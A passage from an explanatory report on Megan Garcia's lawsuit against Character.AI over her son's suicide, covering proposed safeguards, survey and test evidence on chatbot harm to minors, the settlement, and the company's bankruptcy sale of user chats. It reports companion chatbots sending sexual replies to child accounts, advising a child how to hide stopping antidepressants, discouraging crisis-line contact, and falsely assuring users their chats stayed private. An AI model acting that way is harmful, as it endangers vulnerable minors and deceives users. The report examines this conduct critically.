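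Doe's position is closer to that of a customer who bought a faulty product. She told senators that she isn't against AI, and she most wants a safety rating she can trust. In their written answers, she and Garcia give examples of how ratings and parental controls fail. Apple has rated some social media apps as suitable from age 12, although the apps' own rules require users to be at least 13. A game rated for four-year-olds can contain a link to YouTube that bypasses a parent's block.

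None of the three thinks parental controls are enough. Garcia wrote that they "may be better than absolutely nothing", and Raine called them a bare minimum. In April 2026, Garcia, the Raines and Mandi Furniss (previously identified as Doe) urged senators to choose the GUARD Act over bills that put most of the burden on families, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. They didn't name the CHATBOT Act, but it relies on "family accounts" that parents manage, and OpenAI had welcomed it.

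### The safeguards applied to Sewell's case

Garcia's demands can be tested against her account of her son's last year, which is detailed enough to show when each measure could have made a difference. No court has confirmed the account, and nobody can know whether any of the measures would have saved him.

| Safeguard | Where it might have acted | Where it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit with verification | In April 2023, when he first used the app at 14 | He might have used an adult's account |
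| Testing before release | Before the 2022 launch, if testers had found sexual replies to child accounts | A short test could miss the effects of a relationship that lasted months |
| Crisis protocol | When he wrote openly about suicide | In his last exchange he wrote of coming home |
| Alert to parents | At the same moments, if his account had been linked to theirs | His parents didn't know what the app was, so they had little reason to link accounts |
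| Disclosure and therapist ban | When a character presented itself as a licensed therapist | He already knew that he was talking to an AI |
| Liability in court | Before launch, if the founders had feared lawsuits | A lawsuit usually comes after the harm |
| Parents' access to chats | When his mother checked his phone | She would have needed to know that the app was worth checking |
| No preemption | After his death, by keeping Florida law available to his family | It couldn't have protected him directly |

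The age limit would have acted first, before he formed any attachment. It might even have worked through his monthly subscription, because under the GUARD Act a payment card alone wouldn't prove that he was an adult. The bank's age information would have to come from a verified ID. A child flag would have been less reliable for him, because he looked for old devices when his parents took his phone, and they would have had to set the flag on every one.

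Several of the other safeguards depend on the age check. A company can't alert a child's parents unless it knows the user is a child and who the parents are. If Character.AI had been required to get Garcia's consent, she would have known about the app from the start, and being told it was "just an AI bot" might not have reassured her.

Liability would have helped Sewell only if fear of it had led the company to change the product beforehand. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, writes that Garcia described a failure "that should not have required a lawsuit to expose". When Character.AI launched, no family in the United States had sued an AI company for wrongful death, so its founders had no such case to learn from.

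Sewell's last evening is the hardest case for these demands. He talked about coming home, and a program would have had a better chance of understanding what he meant if it had also considered what he had written about suicide in earlier chats. But the company would then have had to keep a record of his mental health, which Garcia doesn't want chatbots to do.

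## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm minors?

The parents' demands depend on the claim that chatbots harm minors, and the evidence for that claim is uneven. Testers have repeatedly got companion chatbots to send sexual or dangerous replies to accounts posing as children. It is less certain how often real children receive such replies, and less certain still whether chatbots make minors lonelier or more likely to hurt themselves. The evidence comes from individual cases, surveys, such tests, and studies that compare users or follow them over time, and each type is relevant to only some of these questions.

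### Cases and chat logs

A chat log is the best record of what a program wrote to a particular child because it is dated and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Journalists counted 55 times that Juliana Peralta told a character in the app that she felt suicidal, a finding that holds whatever caused her death.

A chat log can't show what a child would have done without the chatbot. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and OpenAI says Adam Raine's problems began before he used ChatGPT. A chatbot might deepen a child's distress or only be where the child expresses it, and the child's messages could look much the same in both cases. The chatbot's replies are more revealing, because a reply that encourages suicide is dangerous even if nobody can measure its effect.

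The known cases are also unrepresentative. Families call a lawyer when something terrible has happened, so the roughly 250 people who contacted Meetali Jain's organisation are no guide to how many users came to no harm or found some comfort. Sam Altman's estimate of weekly suicides among ChatGPT users doesn't show that the program caused them, because with so many users, many such deaths would occur even if it had no effect.

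### How many teenagers use companions?

The best-known figure is that 72 per cent of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. In the same survey, 52 per cent used companions at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent used them every day. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Using ChatGPT that way counted, but using it for homework help didn't.

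The sample was reasonably good. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of the teenagers came from a panel based on random sampling and 341 from one that wasn't. The survey's wording may have been a bigger problem. Michael Robb, who led the research, told Klein for *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (2025) that the result was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

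A second survey gives some support to his suspicion. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) drew on answers from 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, from a panel based on random sampling. Pew asked whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" (Pew Research Center, 2025). Only 64 per cent said yes, even though the question covered every kind of chatbot and Pew asked it several months later. Part of the gap may come from teenagers who tried a companion once and stopped, since they might not say they "ever use" one.

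Common Sense Media has since surveyed younger children too, for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). That survey asked about AI of any kind, including the summaries above Google's search results.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Ever | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | AI companions | 72% | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Any AI chatbot | 64% | 28% |
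| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Any AI | 86% | 24% |

The 72 per cent includes teenagers who have tried an AI companion only once, while the 28 per cent covers daily use of any chatbot, including ChatGPT for homework. Together they don't show that most teenagers talk to an AI companion every day, and neither measures what worries Garcia most, which is a child in a close and continuing relationship with a character. The 13 per cent figure comes closer. In Pew's survey, 9 per cent of teenagers said they used Character.AI at all.

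Surveys of teenagers' chatbot use are often misreported. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that nearly a third of teenagers used chatbots daily, and that 16 per cent "of those teens" did so several times a day or almost constantly. This understated heavy use, because Pew's 16 per cent was a share of all teenagers, and so more than half of the daily users. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) overstated use by describing the 72 per cent who had ever tried an AI companion as three in four who "use AI for companionship".

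The surveys agree more closely on why teenagers use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same Pew survey, found that 54 per cent had used chatbots for schoolwork, 16 per cent for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found that 12 per cent used companions for emotional or mental health support, and 8 per cent for romance or flirting. The United States has more than 20 million people of that age, so 12 per cent is well over two million.

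In Robb and Mann's survey, about a third of companion users said a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable, usually only once or twice. In the 2026 survey, 17 per cent of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. "Uncomfortable" could mean anything from a silly reply to a sexual one, and a child may not object to a message that would alarm a parent. But the finding that few children told an adult is consistent with what Garcia and other parents say about how little they knew.

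### Accounts posing as children

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study of Character.AI by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, contains the most detailed count of harmful replies. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, opened an account for each and picked ten characters likely to appeal to each child. Every character already had at least 5,000 interactions, so none was obscure.

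The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that came up with ideas and asked questions of their own. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful interactions:

- 296 of grooming and sexual exploitation;
- 173 of emotional manipulation and addiction;
- 98 of violence or harm to the user or others;
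- 58 of mental health risks;
- 44 of racism and hate speech.

One character told a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Others told children to keep a sexual relationship secret.

One harmful reply every five minutes in this test doesn't mean that an average child received them at that rate. The researchers counted each harmful reply separately, so one long sexual scene could add many to the total of 669. Their categories were broad, and included characters that claimed to feel abandoned as well as characters that threatened violence. The researchers also brought up sensitive subjects in some conversations. They spent their longer sessions with the most engaging characters, which may be realistic, since a child would also give up on a dull one.

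The test is convincing evidence that the app's protections failed. Character.AI had announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and the testers gave a child's age both when registering the accounts and in the chat. The groups published the full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies themselves. The results predate the company's decision later in 2025 to end open-ended chats for minors.

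Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that the testers easily drew out sexual role-play and dangerous advice. The full assessment, *Social AI Companions*, adds that when testers mentioned friends who were worried about their use of the app, companions discouraged them from listening. The assessment gives examples rather than rates, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

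In November 2025 the same partners published tests of four general chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that the work took four months. The testers used teen accounts where a company offered them, and covered 13 mental health conditions. They stated a problem outright in some messages and revealed symptoms gradually in other conversations.

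The chatbots often handled the blunt messages well, and Common Sense Media said the companies had made real progress in responding to explicit talk of suicide. In longer conversations, the chatbots missed warning signs, focused on side issues and offered general advice when they should have referred the teenager to a professional. The testers didn't measure whether teenagers follow such advice or how they fare afterwards.

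Outside checks on these tests are rare, though Torney told the Senate that *The Washington Post* had reviewed Common Sense Media's earlier test of Meta AI and corroborated many of the results. Such checks matter because Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action both campaign for limits on children's use of chatbots, and testers who look for failures are likely to find some. A random sample of minors' real conversations would show much better how often failures occur, but only the companies have those conversations.

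The tests also suggest that design matters, as Garcia argues. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. They rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk but also described what a safer design would look like.

### Do chatbots make children lonelier?

To find out whether chatbots harm children, researchers have to compare children who use them with similar children who don't, or follow the same children over time. The 2026 Common Sense Media survey offers a simple comparison. Among children who used AI every day, 54 per cent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never.

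The difference in happiness was smaller. Daily users rated their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. Still, more than 80 per cent of daily users gave a score of 7 or higher.

A gap of 21 percentage points in loneliness is large enough to take seriously, but it could have several causes. AI might take time away from friends, or lonely children might turn to AI. Another factor, such as age, might also contribute to both. Older children use AI more, and if they are also lonelier, age would explain part of the gap. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey can't establish the cause. The survey question also covered homework tools and search summaries, so the result isn't specifically about companion chatbots.

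Other answers in the survey suggest that loneliness does lead some children to AI. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48 per cent had discussed their feelings or problems with it, compared with 31 per cent of those who made friends easily. Chatbots could still harm these children. In written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein described a possible cycle in which teenagers who struggle with people retreat to a chatbot, get less social practice, and then struggle even more.

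Prinstein wrote that some studies of adults found that companions reduced loneliness in the short term, while others that followed people over time found that loneliness led people to use companions, which then made them lonelier. He said that studies of adolescents at a single point in time "consistently" link AI companionship to greater loneliness and poorer mental health. But he gave no effect sizes, and the only source he cited for this passage was an unpublished manuscript about young adults, which is weak support for a claim about 14-year-olds.

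He also wrote that children are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. In the newer survey, however, 56 per cent of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32 per cent to a friend and only 5 per cent to a chatbot. Worryingly, the figure for chatbots rose to 16 per cent among the least happy children. An average can hide a small group at much greater risk, and Garcia's campaign is mainly about that group.

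Some teenagers report benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39 per cent of companion users said they had used social skills from those chats in real life, most often to start a conversation. Eighty per cent spent more time with friends than with companions, so most users are probably not replacing people with software. In the 2026 survey, 39 per cent of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. These are the children's own reports, and nobody checked whether their social lives improved or whether they got help.

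ITIF still described the effects of AI companions as under-researched in August 2026. Researchers can't ethically assign depressed 14-year-olds to a chatbot that might harm them, but they could study teenagers before and after they lose access to one. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors made such a study possible, if someone had measured how its young users were doing beforehand.

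### What would a court have needed?

A death after chatbot use doesn't by itself prove that the chatbot caused it, just as a death during therapy doesn't prove that the therapist did. People in distress look for someone to talk to, so chatbot users and therapy patients will both include people who were already at risk.

To win her civil case, Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that the app more likely than not contributed to Sewell's death, though it wouldn't have had to be the only cause. She would also have had to link his death to the faults she alleged, such as the lack of a crisis protocol, and not just show that he used the app heavily and was unhappy.

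The companies could have argued that Garcia's son might have died anyway because of his depression or his troubles at school. They could also have argued that suicide is a person's own act, so they did not legally cause his death. Courts have often accepted that argument, although it is weaker when the defendant could have foreseen the danger. Garcia's evidence of what the founders knew would therefore have mattered in deciding both cause and blame.

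At trial, experts would probably have had to address whether a companion chatbot can contribute to a teenager's suicide and whether Character.AI's chatbot contributed to the death of Garcia's son. The few studies of groups of users mainly address the first question. A federal judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, so Garcia's lawyers might have had to defend those studies before a jury heard about them.

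The second question, whether the app caused Sewell's death, depends on the details of his life. A jury could have compared the times of his messages with his school and medical records, and heard from his family and therapist. It might also have seen the unpublished message that Garcia's lawyers considered their strongest evidence. A clear exchange minutes before his death could persuade jurors more than any survey, but they would still have had to decide what he would have done without it.

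No jury ruled on the evidence, because the parties settled before trial. Judge Conway had decided only that the case could go ahead. Duffy reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the agreement, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. These settlements are poor evidence either way, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, while a family with strong evidence may settle rather than face years of appeals.

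### Acting before there is proof

Lawmakers don't have to meet a court's standard of proof. A regulator can recall a toy with dangerous small parts before any child chokes on them, and supporters of chatbot laws argue for the same approach. "We don't need to wait for long-term studies to act," Prinstein told the Senate Judiciary Committee. He argued that decades of research on adolescents already show what the main dangers are.

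Garcia had already cited the late development of impulse control in her complaint. Prinstein added that the parts of the brain that drive cravings for attention and approval develop quickly at puberty, which leaves a gap of several years that an agreeable chatbot could exploit. This is a reasonable inference from what psychologists know about teenagers, but they can't use it to predict how large the effect will be or which children will be worst affected.

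The American Psychological Association's health advisory concludes that AI systems designed for adults are inappropriate for young people and need safeguards suited to their development. This is narrower than Common Sense Media's advice that nobody under 18 should use companions, because it allows for products designed for teenagers.

Robb and Mann also argue that when so many teenagers use a product, harm to even a small percentage affects a large number of them. ITIF replies that the same uncertainty applies to the benefits, and that lawmakers who act too quickly could take away something that helps. By the same reasoning about scale, a large number of teenagers would benefit even if only a small percentage found support in a chatbot.

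The more a law burdens people, the more evidence it should need. The tests are enough to justify stopping chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, because that is wrong whether or not it leads to self-harm. A crisis protocol is also easy to defend, since it doesn't affect most conversations and could save a life. Keeping all minors away from companions is harder to justify because it would remove the good conversations along with the bad. Its supporters need some reason to think that the harm outweighs the benefit for minors as a group, or that no less restrictive measure can protect the vulnerable ones. Research can't yet show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The repeated failure of Character.AI's protections for teenagers is some evidence that less restrictive measures don't work, although other companies may do better.

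The rival CHATBOT Act would direct the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children's social development. Following 14-year-olds to adulthood would take at least four years, and by then the chatbots they used at the start would probably be long out of date.

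## What did the January 2026 settlement resolve?

The settlement ended Garcia's claims against Character.AI, its two founders and Google without a trial. The parties haven't published its terms, and no court has decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters. The company filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlement, and by December 2026 it was preparing to transfer its users' conversations to a new owner.

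### What Character.AI had already changed

After Garcia sued, Character.AI announced safety features that it called "designed especially with teens in mind", according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Some came in December 2024, and the features eventually included parental controls, which help only parents who know about the app.

Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that, shortly after Garcia's suit, journalists at the technology site Futurism found many characters on the app that were devoted to suicide. Some of their profiles advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the characters romanticised suicide in conversation. When a tester said they wanted help from other people, one character replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line, which a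 crisis protocol should encourage. The new features didn't solve the app's wider problems. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action's researchers, posing as children, still received hundreds of harmful replies.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced a much bigger change. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that by 25 November the company would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then it would restrict their use in other ways, and it promised to build a separate version of the app for them.

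Garcia's two lead lawyers reacted differently. Matthew Bergman said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Meetali Jain called the ban a good first step but complained that the company had limited the product only after children were harmed. She also said that the ban gave companies no new reason to design safer chatbots, and that adults could be manipulated too. Her criticism is fair, because the ban removed children from the product without making the product safer. But for a boy like Sewell, who first opened the app at 14, an effective ban would have mattered more than a better design.

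Garcia had called the decision bittersweet and doubted that the company could enforce it. In a statement to Bloomberg Government, she called its plan for age verification "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Enforcement depended on accurate age checks, since a child whom the company mistook for an adult could carry on as before.

A year later the company said in court filings that it had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Minors could still use other parts of the app, so the figure doesn't mean the ban had failed. It suggests that the company had identified a large number of minors, but it doesn't show how many the company had missed, which was Garcia's question.

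*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the families' lawyers also worried that suddenly losing access could psychologically harm children who had come to depend on their characters. The company had allowed about four weeks for the change. Sewell searched for old devices after his parents took his phone, which makes the concern hard to dismiss.

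The ban would have been of limited use to Garcia at trial. Federal rules generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. Her lawyers could still have cited the ban if the company had argued that keeping minors out wasn't feasible. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that new limits don't erase past events and that the lawsuits would probably continue, which they did for ten more weeks.

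### The agreement of 7 January

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" covering all the claims between them. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) quotes the phrase from their filing. "Mediated" means that a neutral person helped the two sides negotiate, and "in principle" usually means that they have agreed on the main terms but still have to complete the final contract.

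The defendants settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. One of the cases Nolan describes matches the Texas case that Mandi Furniss, first identified as Jane Doe, brought over her son. He had won the right to return to court three months before the settlement, after a long dispute over arbitration. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the settled cases involved the suicides of two teenagers, probably Sewell and Juliana Peralta.

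A month before the settlement, Garcia's lawyers were still trying to keep Noam Shazeer in the case, arguing that he had controlled Character Technologies so completely that the law should treat him and the company as one. If Judge Conway had agreed, Shazeer might have been held personally liable for what the company's chatbot wrote to a child. The settlement covered Shazeer and his co-founder, so she did not have to decide the question.

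Conway dismissed and closed Garcia's case because the two sides had told her that day that they had settled. She did not find that the terms were fair or that either side was right. JURIST reported that the parties then had 90 days to finalise the agreement, or to reopen the case for good cause. The Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the agreements.

### What happened after the 90 days?

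The 90 days ran out on 7 April. On 10 April the court granted the parties' request for more time to seek a final order or reopen the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) of 11 June. The extension suggests the parties hadn't finished the paperwork by then, but it isn't evidence that the deal was falling apart. In June the court still described the case as settled and closed.

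That order dealt with a side dispute about lawyers' fees. In February an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, had claimed a share of anything Garcia and Sewell's father received. It argued that one of the lawyers on the case had been its employee and had signed an agreement with the parents in February 2025. When the court asked for proof, the firm couldn't produce a signed agreement, and its own records showed that the lawyer had joined only in April 2025. The court called the firm's statement "demonstrably untrue" and threw out the claim.

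The dispute is one of the few public clues about whether the settlement included a payment, since a firm is unlikely to fight for a percentage of a settlement unless it expects one. But the order gives no amount, and the firm had complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal, so its claim is poor evidence of what the parties agreed.

### What the parties kept private

Nolan reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Companies rarely admit fault when they settle, because other families could use the admission against them. Lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment to her, and Google didn't immediately respond.

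Nobody outside the case knows whether the company also promised to change its product. Garcia's complaint had asked for several changes, including that the company delete models it had trained on improperly obtained data. Character.AI evidently didn't agree to destroy all its models, because it put them up for sale later that year. It may have accepted some of her other demands, but regulators and other parents would have no way to check whether it kept its word.

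The public also doesn't know whether Garcia ever received Sewell's last messages, which the company had claimed were confidential. Her lawyers could have tried to show them to a jury in open court, but because the case settled, the public may never see them.

The settlement may restrict what the parties can say about each other, as settlements often do. Nearly a week after the agreement became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts" on safety in AI design, Duffy reported. Garcia went on campaigning for new laws that spring, so a broad ban on speaking seems unlikely, but she might still be unable to discuss the terms or criticise the company in certain ways.

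Character.AI and the law firm also said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety over the past year and that Character.AI would urge other companies to adopt similar standards. This praise is striking because the law firm had accused the company of exploiting children. It's consistent with what Bergman had said about the ban in October, but the two sides had also just made a deal and had good reason to be polite. Because the statement came from them and not from Garcia, it isn't reliable evidence of her view of the company.

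Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, was less conciliatory. Its policy counsel, Haley Hinkle, said in the group's *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026) that she was pleased the families would receive "some small measure of justice". She warned against treating the settlement as an ending and called on Congress to pass a law on chatbots without waiting for the courts or for more deaths. The settlement strengthened her argument, because the best-known American lawsuit over a companion chatbot would no longer produce a verdict.

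### The questions that no court answered

A settlement is a private contract and sets no precedent. Conway's May 2025 order still stands, but only a higher court could have set a precedent binding the federal trial courts in Florida. The losing side could have appealed after a trial, but the settlement removed that possibility.

The settlement left the First Amendment question as Conway had left it, with no final ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. Another company can still argue the point before a different judge, and can also contest Conway's view that the app is a product when a claim concerns its design. By settling, Garcia gave up the chance of an appeals court ruling in agreement with Conway that families across the region could have relied on, but she also avoided the risk of a contrary ruling that could have become a serious obstacle for them.

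The case also leaves open how strict the law should be. Garcia wanted strict liability, which would make Character.AI responsible for a defective product even if nobody could prove that the company had been careless. JURIST contrasts her position with the view of John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability presumes courts can weigh all its consequences. He thinks judges see the person who was hurt but not the many people a useful AI system helps, so strict liability could keep good products off the market.

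McGinnis's argument is more convincing for an AI system that reads medical scans than for one that plays a teenager's girlfriend, because the medical system's hidden benefits are probably much larger. Garcia had also prepared for a court to agree with him. Her negligence claims would have survived even if her strict liability claims had failed, and a trial could have shown whether she could prove negligence.

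### The bankruptcy of October 2026

The January settlements covered only the families who had sued. State governments weren't parties and could still take action over the same conduct. Kentucky sued Character.AI, and the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, told a court in October that 46 states and territories were investigating it, KQED reported.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In a sworn declaration, Adams blamed high legal costs, the company's struggle to make a profit, and investors' worries about litigation. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and also blamed the high cost of developing its technology. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion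 in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Garcia's lawsuit was the first of the lawsuits that worried investors, so she probably had some part in the company's decline, though it's difficult to say how large. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and it's unclear how much of that went to lawyers and settlements. Its monthly users also appear to have fallen from more than 20 million to about 12 million, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting users. The ban on open-ended chat for minors may explain some of the drop. The bankruptcy fits Garcia's allegation that Google's 2024 deal left Character Technologies a shell, but the company stayed in business for two years after the deal.

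Dozens of state attorneys general quickly warned the bankruptcy court that any buyer would have to deal with the app's problems. In a notice of 14 October they alleged that the company had sold it as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia had made almost the same allegation about what the founders knew, but she settled before a jury could consider it. The states may still be able to test it, because bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits but generally lets states go on enforcing their consumer protection laws, although collecting a fine from a bankrupt company is much harder.

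#### Are the families' settlements safe?

It is unclear whether Character.AI still owed the families anything when it filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law sometimes lets a company recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing, so the families might have to return money they received after early July 2026. They can probably keep anything paid before then. If Character.AI hadn't paid them, they would probably have to wait with its other creditors and might receive only part of what it had promised.

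Garcia is better placed than many creditors because she also settled with Google and the two founders, and Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't cancel anything they agreed to pay. Without seeing the terms, though, outsiders can't tell how the defendants divided the cost.

The families can't expect the app's new owner to cover any shortfall. Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms doesn't take on the old debts, and creditors seek payment from the sale money instead. The cash offered at auction was $44.7 million, less than the company owed even before the costs of the bankruptcy.

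### The sale of users' conversations

Two buyers won the auction in early December. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence that covers some of the company's technology but not the app or any chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app itself, along with the brand, the AI models, and users' accounts and conversations. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

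The buyer has no track record for users to judge. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that its owners formed it on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and that its first offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from users. An investment fund called Octave Fund I backs the buyer.

Character.AI denies that it is selling its users' secrets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that the buyer isn't a data dealer and will keep the platform running, and that the chats are moving so that people can keep their characters and histories. That explanation is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But a new owner could also resell the chats or train models on them, unless a contract, privacy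 policy or court order prevents it.

#### What did users agree to?

US bankruptcy law restricts a company's sale of personal data if its privacy policy prohibited transferring the data to outsiders on the day it filed for bankruptcy. A sale that breaks such a promise requires a court hearing and a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the judge on how the sale would affect consumers. Character.AI argued that it didn't need an ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer.

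The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, disagreed and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the official called the policy "opaque" and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. An earlier version, from August 2025, let the company disclose "certain information" in a sale. A user could easily have read that without realising it might cover all their messages, including romantic or desperate ones.

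The official also found that the chatbot told users who asked whether their chats were private that nothing would be shared without explicit permission. This was the same kind of fault as the characters' claims to be human, because a language model can produce a reassuring answer unrelated to the company's policy.

The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. supported the request. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider appointing an ombudsman but didn't order it to. The states had also set nine conditions for anyone who took over the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company offered to bidders contained none of them. The judge could still impose similar terms when he rules on the sale.

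By December, 42 attorneys general were objecting, asking that the buyer keep Character.AI's original privacy promises and that there be limits on the transfer or resale of sensitive conversations, especially those of minors. Privacy groups were harsher. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a comment that EPIC's *AI Weekly* reprinted. That overstates the problem, because the law does hold a company to a clear promise not to pass on data, though it gives much less protection to people who accepted a vague one.

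#### The children's chats

The company gave the states part of what they wanted on minors. It said it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data connected with them, to the buyer. The News International put the number of minors' accounts in the United States at more than 2 million, out of roughly 21 million.

This protection depends on the same age checks that Garcia questioned in 2025. If a 15-year-old has convinced the company that she is an adult, her chats could move with the adults' accounts. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 is now an adult, and the company also didn't explain in its announcement whether it will treat those old messages as a child's data or an adult's.

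Sewell would have been 17 at the time of the auction, so his account should stay out of the sale if the company uses his real date of birth. The announcement leaves open what will happen to the records the buyer doesn't take. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that other families and the states still need. Judge Shannon was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete it by the end of the year.

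## How did she campaign after the settlement?

Garcia kept campaigning after the January 2026 settlement, but made fewer public appearances than in 2025. She spoke beside Florida's governor in March, signed a letter to Senate leaders in April, went to Washington the same week for a committee vote, and gave a television interview in July. News reports repeated much of what she had said in 2025, which can make her seem more active, and more openly critical of Character.AI, than she was.

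A Fox report on the April vote included a video of Garcia's interview on *Fox News Sunday*, but Fox News lists the interview under 30 November 2025, more than five weeks before the settlement.

### Her appeal to the Florida House

Garcia's work in her home state also began before the settlement. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted the legislature to pass an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", which would have given parents control over their children's use of chatbots. ClickOrlando (2025) reported that Garcia spoke at one of his news conferences in early December 2025 and said Sewell's last interactions were with "this AI chat bot, Character.AI". Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025) shows her and Sewell's father with the governor at a roundtable later that month.

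The first sign of Garcia's campaign in Florida after the settlement is a speech that Janet Kelly, a former Virginia health secretary, gave on her behalf at New College in early February. Citizen Portal's *Panel highlights family account linking Character AI chatbot to teen's suicide* (2026) describes the event. Kelly said that Sewell had talked to a character on Character.AI for several hours a day, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Governor DeSantis renews warning of A.I. accessibility*.

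DeSantis held another roundtable on 6 March, but there is no sign that Garcia took part. Tampa Bay 28's *With time running out, DeSantis revives push for AI protections* quotes a different mother, Mandi Furniss, who had sued Character.AI over her son.

Garcia gave her own speech about a week later. The only detailed account is Citizen Portal's *Mother urges passage of AI Bill of Rights after teen's death* (2026), an AI-written summary of an official video, dated 14 March. It misspells Sewell's surname, so its quotations may also contain errors. According to the summary, Garcia described contacting families and legislators around the country and then asked the Florida House to pass the bill. "Florida families deserve leaders who have put them first," she said.

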